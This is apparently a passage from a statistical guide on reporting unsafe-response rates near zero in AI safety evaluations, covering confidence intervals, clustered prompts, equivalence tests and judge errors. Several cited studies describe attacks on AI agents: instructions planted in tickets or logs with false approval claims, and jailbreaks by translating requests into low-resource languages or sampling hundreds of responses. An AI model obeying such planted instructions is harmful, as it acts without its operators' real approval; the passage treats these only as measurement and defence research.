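With 200 responses, the Wald interval's coverage falls from 94% to 80% when the true rate rises from 1.4% to 1.5%. When exactly one response is unsafe, the interval's upper limit is 1.48%, so it contains a true rate of 1.4% but not 1.5%. About 15% of runs at these rates have exactly one unsafe response, so coverage drops sharply when their intervals no longer contain the true rate. At the lowest rates, nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate come from runs with no unsafe responses, where the interval has no width.

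These figures are much worse than the average in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, where 95% Wald intervals based on 100 questions contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. But they drew the true rates evenly from the whole range between 0% and 100%, and the Wald interval works reasonably well over most of that range.

The Wilson interval also misses the true rate too often when that rate is very low. With a true rate of 0.08%, about 15% of runs contain at least one unsafe response, and the interval then starts at 0.09% or higher. It lies entirely above the true rate, so the system looks slightly less safe than it is. The Wald interval mostly misses by lying below the true rate, which is a much worse error when the unsafe rate is near 0% and the interval's main purpose is to give an upper limit.

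For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian method that starts with a distribution of plausible rates and updates it with the data. For larger samples, they recommend the Agresti-Coull interval, a simplified version of the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and call the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide in practice. However, the Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage never falls below 95%, which may justify some extra width when understating a harm rate would have serious consequences.

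When none of 200 responses is unsafe, the Clopper-Pearson interval is slightly narrower than the Wilson interval, with an upper limit of 1.83% rather than 1.88%. The Bayesian intervals differ more. If all rates are assumed equally plausible beforehand, as Bowyer and colleagues assume, the interval runs from 0.01% to 1.82%, which excludes a rate of exactly zero even though no response was unsafe. The Jeffreys interval has an upper limit of only about 1.2%. Any of these is far better than the Wald interval, but a reader can't compare two published upper limits without knowing which method produced each.

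Better coverage near 0% and 100% requires a wider interval. *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002) compared the average lengths of five intervals. Agresti-Coull was always the longest. The other alternatives were shorter than the Wald interval except when the true rate was near 0% or 100%, where the Wald interval is short only because it leaves out much of the uncertainty.

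### A published result: 0 unsafe actions in 240

Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, tested AI agents that help run computer networks. In each scenario, an agent received a task and a ticket, log, chat message or similar text, then chose one tool. In 80 scenarios, the text contained a planted instruction, such as a false claim that a manager had already approved a change to the network. They ran three language models on these 80 scenarios at temperature 0, giving 240 results for each defence.

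With no defence, 82.5% of the actions were unsafe. The strongest defence was a policy gate, a program that checks the official approval record before allowing a high-impact action. With the gate, 0 of 240 actions were unsafe, and Shayoni and colleagues reported a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 1.58%, where the upper limit is 3.84/243.84. A Wald interval would have been 0% to 0%, and a Clopper-Pearson interval 0% to 1.53%.

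The report includes the count, the denominator, the interval and the method's name, so a reader can check the result. But the Wilson formula treats the 240 results as independent trials, although they come from 80 scenarios, each used three times.

Another defence in the same study blocked the tool for changing the network's configuration and allowed everything else, which left 12 unsafe actions in 240. The published Wilson interval for this rate of 5% is 2.9% to 8.5%. All 12 came from attacks that tried to expose sensitive information about the network, and blocking the configuration tool did nothing to stop those. There were four such scenarios, and all three models failed on every one, so the result contains four separate failures, each counted three times. With the scenario as the unit, the count is 4 of 80 and the Wilson interval is 2.0% to 12.2%.

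For the policy gate, none of the three models took an unsafe action in any of the 80 scenarios. Counting by scenario gives 0 of 80, with an upper limit of 4.6% instead of 1.58%.

The 4.6% figure reflects only sampling uncertainty, which may not be the most important kind here. The gate is a fixed rule, and in the attack scenarios the required approval was missing or did not match, so it would have blocked the same kind of unapproved change in 80 scenarios or 80,000. It could fail if the approval records were out of date or an attacker had altered them. Shayoni and colleagues therefore limit their claim to cases where the records are sound, and an interval from this experiment cannot show how often they are.

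### Counting independent units

Several responses to the same prompt give a better estimate for that prompt, but they don't count as new prompts. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, tested five language models on harmful requests in seven areas, such as human trafficking and surveillance. Each area had 20 scenarios, and each model answered each request for help three times at a temperature of 0.7. This gave 300 responses per area, but only 100 combinations of model and scenario. When Bugaud calculated the intervals from whole combinations instead of single responses, they were about 1.4 times wider.

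Kaur describes the standard correction, which is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses in each group, and ρ is the correlation between responses in the same group, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of independent responses that would carry the same information. With groups of 10 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, it is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 70% smaller than the number of responses.

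An interval 1.4 times wider means a variance about twice as large. With three responses per group, Bugaud's result therefore implies a correlation of about 0.5, and his 300 responses carry about as much information as 150 independent ones.

Even that may be too generous if the conclusion is about harmful requests in general. All five models answered the same 20 scenarios, and a request that gets past one model may well get past the others. Bugaud found that differences between scenarios within an area accounted for 26% of the variation in his results, and differences between models for 15%. The right unit depends on the claim, and for a claim about new scenarios the number of units is closer to 20 than to 100.

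Kaur gives an example from the documentation of Anthropic's older model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported four cases in which the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Counted by prompt, the result is 4 of 328, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the document omitted the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, which readers would need to calculate the rate per response. If each of the four prompts had between one and five harmful responses, that rate could be anything from 0.24% to 1.2%.

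When there are no unsafe responses, researchers can't estimate ρ from the results because every label is the same, leaving no variation to attribute to the prompts or to chance. Under Kaur's reporting template, they can give an upper bound on ρ instead. In the template, Kaur also asks for a Clopper-Pearson interval based on the actual counts and a separate interval from a model of the grouping. An effective sample size doesn't belong in the Clopper-Pearson formula because it is not a real count.

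A simpler method is to count groups. Suppose the 200 prompts in the running example had been 20 questions with ten paraphrases each, and no response was unsafe. Then 0 of 20 questions had an unsafe response, which gives a Wilson upper limit of 16.1%. The rate per response can't be higher than the rate of questions with at least one unsafe response, so the same limit applies to both. This limit is cautious because it ignores any extra information from the paraphrases. If the paraphrases behave almost independently, the right limit is much closer to the 1.88% for 200 independent responses, but a run without failures can't show whether they do.

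### Why the bootstrap fails when nothing goes wrong

The bootstrap is a popular way to calculate intervals without a formula. The software draws a new sample of the same size from the observed responses, with replacement, so a response can appear more than once or not at all. It records the unsafe rate, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the recorded rates as the interval. Drawing whole groups instead of single responses also accounts for repeated responses, and Bugaud obtained his intervals this way.

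With 0 unsafe responses in 200, however, every new sample also consists of 200 safe responses, so the rate is always 0% and the interval is 0% to 0%, as with the Wald formula. Drawing whole groups or repeating the procedure more often doesn't change this.

Tamano (2026), in *First-Crossing Reduction and Inference for No-Rescue Effects under Deterministic Rescue*, simulated how often confidence intervals cover the true rate of a rare event. The paper is about clinical trials in which some patients need emergency medication, but this simulation involves only the estimation of a single event rate. Each simulated study had 1,000 observations and a true rate of 0.05%, or 0.5 events on average. No events occurred in 60.5% of the 20,000 runs. The Wald and bootstrap upper limits were zero in all of those runs, so both methods covered the true rate only 39.5% of the time overall, instead of the intended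 95% or more. Clopper-Pearson and three other methods that keep a positive upper limit after zero events covered the true rate in every run.

This failure occurred even with a sample of 1,000, which would be large for most safety evaluations, because it depends on the expected number of events. When that number is three, about 5% of runs contain no events, and those runs alone account for the entire 5% error rate that a 95% interval allows.

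The problem also affects evaluations that handle repeated responses correctly. Bugaud also ran his scenarios on five commercial models, through a coding product that adds its own filters. Of the 35 combinations of model and subject area, 25 had a rate of 0.0%, and his results table lists these without intervals. The method he used elsewhere in the paper would have given each of them an interval of 0% to 0%.

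Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 0.0% on requests involving corruption, based on about 20 scenarios with three responses to each. If all 60 responses were independent, the Wilson upper limit would be 6.0%. With the scenario as the unit, the limit is about 16%. On surveillance requests, the same model had a rate of 1.7%, or about 1 response in 60. The data are compatible with the same underlying rate in both areas, even though the rates in the table differ.

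### What a run without failures shows

After a run without failures, researchers often want a single number for how high the true rate could still be. The usual limit is the rate at which the probability of no unsafe responses, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.00

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For system A, it gives 3/200, or 1.5%, and the exact solution is 1.49%. If the true rate were above 1.49%, fewer than 5% of runs with 200 prompts would have no unsafe responses. The approximation is good even for small samples. For 20 prompts, it gives 15%, and the exact figure is 13.9%.

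The rule of three gives a lower limit than the 1.83% from Clopper-Pearson because it is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end. Either choice is valid, but a report should state which one it uses. Otherwise, switching from two-sided to one-sided limits would make a system look about a fifth safer.

Solving the equation for n gives the number of prompts a system must pass without a failure to make a given harm rate unlikely. Kaur does this, using the term "false-certification probability" for the chance that a system with a given harm rate produces no failures. A system with a true harm rate of 0.1% would have a 73.1% chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests. Keeping that probability below 5% would require more than 2,995 prompts. If the harm rate were 1%, 299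 would be enough.

Kaur's figures for other combinations show how quickly a clean run loses its value as the harm becomes rarer:

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Her comparison covers eight public test sets, not all of which measure harmful responses. The largest has 2,100 items. Seven are large enough to meet the 5% standard for a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough for a rate of 0.1%.

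Setting an upper limit on one system's harm rate takes far fewer prompts than showing that two low rates differ. Kaur estimates that AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, has only 22.6% power to detect a reduction in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. But if a system gives no harmful responses to those 520 prompts, the one-sided upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

### Kaur's likelihood-ratio argument

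An upper limit excludes high rates, but it does not show how strongly a clean run favours one low rate over another. For that, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the harm rate is elevated, at p₁. Under the second it is acceptable, at p₀, which she usually sets at half of p₁. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For a run of n prompts without failures it is

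likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A person's odds on the elevated rate after the run should be their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the run provided no evidence either way.

Suppose an evaluation has 520 prompts and someone initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run is 0.07 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%, because a clean run is likely under both hypotheses.

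Kaur calculates that reducing the odds of the elevated rate by a factor of ten takes a clean run of 458 prompts if that rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. The necessary reduction depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If it would be 100 times as bad, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds have to fall by a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts at 1% and more than 92,000 at 0.01%. Kaur concludes that for sufficiently rare harms, no fixed set of prompts of a feasible size can provide enough evidence, and that developers should then rely on other kinds.

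The result depends heavily on which two rates are compared. A clean run on 520 prompts can't distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%, but it reduces the odds of 1% against 0.05% by a factor of about 140. Halving a rate is hard to detect, but Kaur chose that comparison because she regards it as the improvement that safety reports claim most often. A regulator who only wants to know that a rate is below 1% needs far less data.

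The same method gives a less intuitive result for a run with exactly one failure. With 520 prompts, an elevated rate of 0.1% and a lower rate of 0.05%, one harmful response raises the odds of the elevated rate by a factor of 1.54, which is stronger evidence than a clean run would have provided for the lower rate. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, one harmful response lowers the odds of the elevated rate, because that rate would have produced about five on average. Kaur correctly describes the clean run as the stronger evidence in this range, but both results favour the lower rate, so this is no reason to dismiss a failure. A single reproducible failure also proves that the system can produce the harmful output, which no number of clean runs can rule out.

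Kaur's calculations assume approximately independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. When prompts are grouped, a run with no harmful responses is more likely at any given harm rate, so more prompts are needed. A stricter judge who also counts borderline responses will find a higher rate. A few hundred prompts can then be enough, but the conclusion applies to the broader category that includes those responses.

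An attack that better separates unsafe systems from acceptable ones can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red-teaming campaign, in which testers adapt their prompts as they go, succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 failed fixed prompts with success rates of 0.1% against unsafe systems and 0.05% against acceptable ones. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both, its failure would provide no evidence of safety. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the testers sent a hundred prompts, because each prompt depended on the responses before it. The campaign's two success rates are difficult to measure in practice, especially the rate for acceptable systems.

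A run with no failures puts a limit on the failure rate only for the kind of prompts tested. If a system fails on a type of request that is common among users but missing from the test, its failure rate in use could be close to 100% however many clean runs it has had. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real messages. Some difference is expected, because the real messages came from ordinary use and the tests are meant to contain harmful requests. It is still unknown whether such tests resemble the requests of people who want to cause harm, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of those requests to compare them with.

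## Comparing two systems by the size of the difference

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.25 for 0 unsafe responses against 3 of 200, which is not significant. This does not show that the two systems are equally safe, because the data are compatible with equal rates and also with a range of differences, such as B's rate being 3 percentage points higher than A's.

The p-value for 0 against 3 hardly changes with the number of prompts, but the range of possible differences shrinks as that number grows:

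| Unsafe responses | Responses per system | Fisher's p-value | Difference, points | 95% interval for the difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 against 3 | 40 | 0.24 | 7.5 | −2.5 to +19.9 |
| 0 against 3 | 200 | 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.6 to +4.3 |
| 0 against 3 | 20,000 | 0.25 | 0.015 | −0.007 to +0.044 |

With 40 responses each, B's unsafe rate might be almost 20 percentage points higher than A's. With 20,000 responses each, the gap is probably no larger than one response in 2,300. A reader who learns only that the difference "was not significant" can't tell these cases apart.

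### Newcombe's interval

A comparison near 0% or 100% should include the count for each system, the difference in percentage points and an interval for that difference. The simplest interval uses the standard error from the z-test and has the same faults as the Wald interval for a single rate. If one system gives 0 unsafe responses of 200 and the other gives 3 of 200, the interval runs from −0.2 to +3.2 points. If neither gives any, it runs from 0 to 0.

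The statistician Robert Newcombe proposed a better one, which combines the Wilson intervals of the two systems. Write p for each observed rate, l and u for the lower and upper Wilson limits, and d for the difference p_B − p_A:

lower limit = d − √[(p_B − l_B)² + (u_A − p_A)²]

upper limit = d + √[(u_B − p_B)² + (p_A − l_A)²]

In the example, the Wilson interval is 0% to 1.88% for A and 0.51% to 4.32% for B. The calculation then goes as follows:

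1. The true difference could be smaller than 1.5 points because B's true rate is lower than it looks (by up to 0.99 points) or because A's is higher (by up to 1.88 points). Both errors are unlikely to be at their largest together, so the formula squares them, adds them and takes the root, which gives 2.1. The lower limit is 1.5 − 2.1 = −0.6 points.
2. The true difference could be larger because B's true rate is higher than it looks, by up to 2.82 points. A's rate can't be lower than zero, so it contributes nothing. The upper limit is 1.5 + 2.8 = +4.3 points.

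*Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index* applies this "square-and-add" method to a measure of medical test accuracy and gives an equivalent formula, in which each squared distance is z² times the variance the rate would have at its Wilson limit. The method works near 0% because it uses the variance at a rate that A could plausibly have, such as 1.88%, instead of the zero variance that the observed rate implies. For two runs of 200 without an unsafe response, it gives an interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points.

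The formula treats the two sets of responses as independent. Newcombe also devised a version for paired results, which accounts for the correlation between the two systems' failures. That correlation is undefined when one system has no failures. The method then sets it to zero, so the interval for the example stays the same.

The evidence for Newcombe's interval is good but incomplete. According to *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*, Newcombe compared eleven methods and found that his covered the true difference more reliably than any simple method, but he mainly studied samples of 5 to 50 and included no exact method. The main alternative is the Miettinen-Nurminen interval, which contains every difference that a particular significance test would not reject. *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*, a guide to statistical software, applies several methods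 to a clinical trial in which 36 of 154 patients responded in one group and 12 of 77 in the other. Newcombe's method gives −3.6 to +17.5 points, Miettinen-Nurminen −3.6 to +17.7, and Wald −2.7 to +18.3. With 0 against 3 of 200, Miettinen-Nurminen gives about −0.4 to +4.3 points, which is again close to Newcombe, while the Wald upper limit is more than a point too low.

### Ratios when one count is zero

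Many readers would rather know the ratio of the two systems' unsafe rates. In the example, that ratio is 1.5% divided by 0%, which is undefined. Ratios are still unstable when the smaller count of unsafe responses is one or two, as the next table shows for 200 responses per system. The table's ratio intervals come from applying the Clopper-Pearson formula to B's share of all unsafe responses.

| Unsafe responses, A and B | Ratio B/A | 95% interval for the ratio | Difference, points | 95% interval for the difference |
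|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | undefined | 0.4 to infinity | 1.5 | −0.6 to +4.3 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 0.2 to 158 | 1.0 | −1.5 to +3.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 0.2 to 18 | 0.5 | −2.3 to +3.4 |

A single changed label can move the ratio from infinity to 3, while the difference moves by half a percentage point. Some software avoids dividing by zero by adding 0.5 to every count, which gives a ratio of 7 for the example. Adding 0.1 would give 31, and readers learn little about the systems from either ratio.

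The ratio also depends on whether the researcher counts safe or unsafe responses. In the same data, B's safe rate is 98.5% of A's, which makes the two systems look nearly equal. The difference is 1.5 percentage points whichever responses are counted.

Ratios become useful once both counts are reasonably large. If A gives 20 unsafe responses in 20,000 and B gives 40 in 20,000, the difference is only 0.1 percentage points, but B's rate is twice A's. The interval for that ratio runs from roughly 1.1 to 3.6. The ratio is probably more informative than the difference for a product with millions of users.

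### Margins and equivalence tests

An interval shows which differences between two systems remain possible. To conclude that the systems are equally safe for practical purposes, researchers must also set a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. They should base it on the consequences of an unsafe response and set it before they see the data, because afterwards they could choose a margin just wide enough to support that conclusion.

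The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests and goes by the abbreviation TOST. For a margin of M points:

1. Test the hypothesis that B's unsafe rate is at least M points above A's.
2. Test the hypothesis that A's unsafe rate is at least M points above B's.
3. If the data reject both at the 5% level, conclude that the true difference lies within the margin.

This reverses the usual burden of proof, because a small sample now makes it harder to claim that the systems are alike. Running two tests requires no correction, since the two hypotheses can't both be true.

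Checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between −M and +M gives the same answer. The level is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error at its own end. For 0 of 200 against 3 of 200, Newcombe's 90% interval is −0.1 to +3.7 points. This lies within a margin of 5 points, so the data support equivalence at that margin, but it extends beyond a margin of 2 points, where the data are inconclusive.

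Suppose A never responds unsafely. If B's true unsafe response rate were 5%, the binomial probability of three or fewer unsafe responses in 200 would be only 0.9%. If B's true rate were 2%, the probability would be 43%, so the result is little evidence against a gap of 2 percentage points.

However, a margin of 5 points is very generous near 0%. Systems with unsafe rates of 0.5% and 4.5% would count as equivalent, although the second fails nine times as often. Any two systems with rates below 5% are equivalent at that margin, because their rates can't differ by 5 points. For a serious harm, the margin might have to be a tenth of a point, which takes far more data. Even if neither system gives a single unsafe response, showing equivalence with Newcombe's interval takes at least 133 prompts for a margin of 2 points, 268 for 1 point, and about 2,700 for 0.1 points.

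A difference can be significant and still lie within the margin. If A gave 0 unsafe responses in 3,000 and B gave 45, B's rate would be 1.5%, and the 90% interval for the difference would be 1.2 to 1.9 points. B would clearly be less safe than A but still equivalent to it at a margin of 2 points. Someone who considers that difference too large to call equivalent would need a smaller margin.

### Non-inferiority

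A developer who replaces one version of a system with another usually wants to know that the new one is not much worse, and doesn't need to rule out that it is better. A non-inferiority test therefore checks only the harmful direction. It is the first TOST step, often run at the stricter 2.5% level, and researchers can do it by checking whether the upper limit of the 95% interval is below the margin.

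In the example that limit is +4.3 points, so B is non-inferior to A at a margin of 5 points but not at 2. If A is the new version instead, the lower limit of −0.6 means A's unsafe rate is probably at most 0.6 points above B's, so A is non-inferior to B even at a margin of 1 point. At a margin of 2 points, the same 400 responses can justify replacing B with A but leave it unclear whether B could replace A.

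The method used to calculate the interval can change the conclusion. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* recalculated the results of trials that tested whether one antibiotic treatment was non-inferior to another. The Wald interval showed non-inferiority in 170 of 216 comparisons, and the Newcombe and Miettinen-Nurminen intervals each showed it in 165. Few conclusions there depended on the method, but the conclusion in the example would if the margin were 4 points, because the Wald upper limit of 3.2 is below the margin and the Newcombe upper limit of 4.3 is above it.

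### Verdicts for comparisons that settle nothing

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, used three verdicts to keep non-significant differences from passing as evidence of equality. They study language models that play the human user in tests of companion chatbots, and they measure how much more readily the simulated user confides in a chatbot that treats it well than in one that treats it badly. For each paired comparison they report one of the following:

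- separable: the difference is significant and the estimate exceeds the margin
- equivalent: the 90% interval from the equivalence test lies entirely within the margin
- undetermined: neither condition holds

One comparison was between simulators trained with and without notes on what a chatbot must do to earn each disclosure. Leaving out the notes changed the score of a 35-billion-parameter model by −0.080 on a scale from −1 to +1, and the verdict was undetermined. For a 122-billion-parameter model, the change was −0.047, with an interval of −0.170 to +0.070, and the verdict was equivalent at a margin of 0.15. The printed interval extends past −0.15 evidently because it is a 95% interval, whereas the verdict depends on the narrower 90% one. A paper that reports a 95% interval but bases its verdict on a 90% interval should print both.

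Liu and colleagues had a formal margin of 0.20 and chose the stricter 0.15 afterwards. Although a margin chosen late is normally suspect, this one could only weaken a claim, because their rule counts a comparison as undetermined whenever the two margins lead to different verdicts.

The scheme has two limits. A separable verdict requires only the estimate to exceed the margin, so the true difference may still be smaller. Equivalence also applies only to the quantity measured. For example, when Liu and colleagues used the two large simulators to rank 12 chatbots, swapping one simulator for the other moved a chatbot by up to three places, while repeating the evaluation with a different random seed moved a chatbot by at most one.

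Whenever Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) claim in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that something made no difference, they state how large a difference they could have detected instead of citing a p-value above 0.05. They study language models that check AI-written clinical notes for missing facts. An optimisation program rewrote the prompt for one such checker, and on 20 consultations the new prompt's accuracy at ordering pairs of complete and incomplete notes was 5.2 points higher than the original's. On 47 consultations that the program had never used, its accuracy was 2.3 points lower than the original's, with an interval for the difference of −7.4 to +2.7. Fox and colleagues conclude that the data exclude gains larger than about 2.7 points. This is more useful than "no significant improvement" because a reader who would care about a 2-point gain can see that one is still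 possible.

The largest gain still compatible with the result is 2.7 points. This is different from the smallest difference that a study could reliably detect, which depends on the design and on the power the researchers want. With 200 prompts per system and a true rate of zero for A, Fisher's test has 80% power to detect a difference of about 4 points, regardless of the results. The upper limit of the interval does depend on the results. It is 4.3 points when the counts are 0 and 3, and 1.9 points when both are 0. The detectable difference is most useful for planning an evaluation, and the interval for reporting it.

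### Equivalence with no room to improve

When a rate is near 0% or 100%, an equivalence test can rule out a large change toward that limit simply because there is little room for one. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) tested software that compiles a famous expert's public work into a file for an AI agent to consult. Among other things, it measured whether such a file helps an agent find problems planted in four engineering tasks. The agent found 95% to 97% of the problems without a file and almost the same share with one. Equivalence tests with a margin of 10 percentage points succeeded in all six comparisons, and every 95% interval for the difference lay between −4.9 and +5.9 points.

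The tests ruled out a loss of 10 points, which was possible. They also ruled out a gain of 10 points, but this was already impossible because an agent that finds 95% to 97% of the problems can gain only 3 to 5 points. Kassis therefore describes the result as "ceiling-limited non-inferiority" and does not claim that the files make no difference. The files might still help on harder tasks. He also discloses that he set the margin after seeing the first round's results but before analysing two further rounds, and that the result may not apply to engineering work in general because the study had only four tasks.

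The same limit applies to safeguards. If a system's unsafe rate is 1.5%, no new safeguard can lower it by more than 1.5 points, so an equivalence test with a 2-point margin can't rule out any possible improvement. Researchers can still show that the safeguard did little harm, but to learn whether it helps, they need requests on which the system fails more often.

Another of Kassis's results has the same counts as the running example but a much smaller denominator. On 20 questions about obscure statements by the experts, the plain agent never named a wrong position, while agents that imitated an expert from memory did so up to four times. Kassis notes that 0 against 3 of 20 is not significant, and bases his claim on four judge models all recording the same pattern. Newcombe's interval for 0 against 3 of 20 is −3.8 to +36.0 points. The judges' agreement makes it less likely that the three errors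 are labelling mistakes, but it does not narrow the interval, because all four scored the same answers.

### Is an interval just a test in another form?

Critics of this approach can argue that replacing a p-value with an interval only changes the notation, because intervals and tests use the same mathematics. A 95% interval can be defined as the set of differences that a test at the 5% level would not reject, so a difference is significant at that level exactly when the interval excludes zero.

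An interval for the difference that excludes zero corresponds exactly to a significant test result only when the interval and the test come from the same method. If one system has 0 events in 200 trials and the other has 5 in 200, Newcombe's 95% interval for the difference is +0.1 to +5.7 points, which excludes zero, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.06, which is not significant at the 5% level. A researcher who reports whichever of the two looks better can mislead readers as easily as one who picks among tests.

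But a p-value tests only one difference, usually zero, while an interval shows the whole range of possible differences. A reader can see from an interval of −0.6 to +4.3 points that the two systems could be equal or 3 points apart, but not 10. Readers with margins of 5 points and 2 points can each draw their own conclusions from it, which they could not do from p = 0.25. This advantage disappears if the reader checks only whether the interval contains zero, so the objection is right about that habit. It is also right that an interval has no special protection against dependent responses or many comparisons.

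A related shortcut, checking whether the two systems' separate intervals overlap, can miss a difference. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination*, a study of models that answer questions about text and images, gives a Wilson interval for each model's accuracy and warns against treating overlap as a formal comparison. For 0 against 5 of 200, the Wilson intervals of 0% to 1.9% and 1.1% to 5.7% overlap, yet the interval for the difference lies entirely above zero.

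### Rates from different studies

So far both systems have answered the same prompts under the same conditions, but readers often compare rates from separate papers. If those rates measure different things, reporting an interval does not make the comparison sound. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss this problem for attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a system to comply. They require that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and that each rate be a valid measurement of its quantity.

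One published comparison that fails the first condition reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack sampled 392 responses to each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The second sampled one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing survival after two years on a new treatment with survival after three years on the old one. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 independent responses will be harmful, so the number of attempts alone can move a system's rate from near 0% to near 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to the model Llama 2 7B fifty times each, without any attack and at a high temperature, and counted a request as a success if any response complied. The success rate was 83%. The best of 17 attacks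 in another study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

The second condition fails when the judge makes different errors on different systems. The expected measured rate is

(share of unsafe responses the judge catches) × (true rate) + (share of safe responses it wrongly flags) × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones. For the second, it catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones.

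Near 0%, almost all responses are safe, so the judge errors that matter most are safe responses wrongly flagged as unsafe. Even if neither system ever responded unsafely, a judge that wrongly flagged none of A's responses and 1.5% of B's would, on average, produce the result of 0 of 200 against 3 of 200. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report of such a difference, in which two judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake that was rare with other models.

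The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate much more than any difference between systems. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three models, with 50 harmful requests each. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any response without a typical refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the response actually helped. Many of the responses had only translated the request back into English. Results also depended on the number and arrangement of attempts. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request led an attack based on fictional scenes by 32 points, but trailed it by 50 after Nguyen and colleagues changed how many attempts each could make.

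Rates from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same requests, number of attempts, definition of success and model settings, and if the judge's errors are similar for both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack, which few studies of such attacks do.

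## Reporting how far the judges agree

In the running example, three labels separate system B from system A. An interval for the difference allows for the choice of prompts but is calculated as if every label were correct. Two or three wrong labels in 200 would hardly matter at a rate of 30%, but at 1.5% they could account for the whole result. Researchers who report a rate near 0% or 100% should therefore include some evidence of how reliable the labels are. They can check the judge against human experts, or have a second judge label the same responses and report how far the two agree.

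### How judge errors distort a low rate

Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and two systems have true unsafe rates of 0.2% and 0.4%. On average, the measured rates will be

- 0.90 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 99.8% = 1.18%
- 0.90 × 0.4% + 0.01 × 99.6% = 1.36%

The second system fails twice as often as the first, but its measured failure rate is only 15% higher. Mistakes make up 85% of the flags for the first system and 73% for the second.

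The judge's false flags add nearly the same amount to both rates, so the measured difference is 0.18 percentage points instead of 0.2. But they also add noise. By the usual approximation, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 62,000 responses per system with this judge, compared with about 11,700 with perfect labels.

A researcher who knows both error rates can work back to the true rate. Epidemiologists do this for imperfect medical tests and call it the Rogan-Gladen correction:

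true rate ≈ (measured rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

The catch rate is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of safe responses that it flags. For the first system, (1.18% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) gives back 0.2%. The correction works for averages over many runs, but a single run of 200 responses can give an impossible answer:

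| Flags in 200 responses | Measured rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −1.12% |
| 1 | 0.5% | −0.56% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.56% |

The corrected rate is negative whenever the measured rate falls below the judge's false-flag rate. If the true rate is 0.2%, this happens in about 32% of runs with 200 responses. Researchers can report such a result as zero, but they can still tell very little from the data about how far above zero the true rate might be.

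The error rates are also estimates. If the judge wrongly flagged 2 of 200 responses that experts had found safe, its estimated false-flag rate would be 1%, with a Wilson interval of 0.3% to 3.6%. Over that range, correcting a measured rate of 1.5% gives values from 1.4% down to −2.4%.

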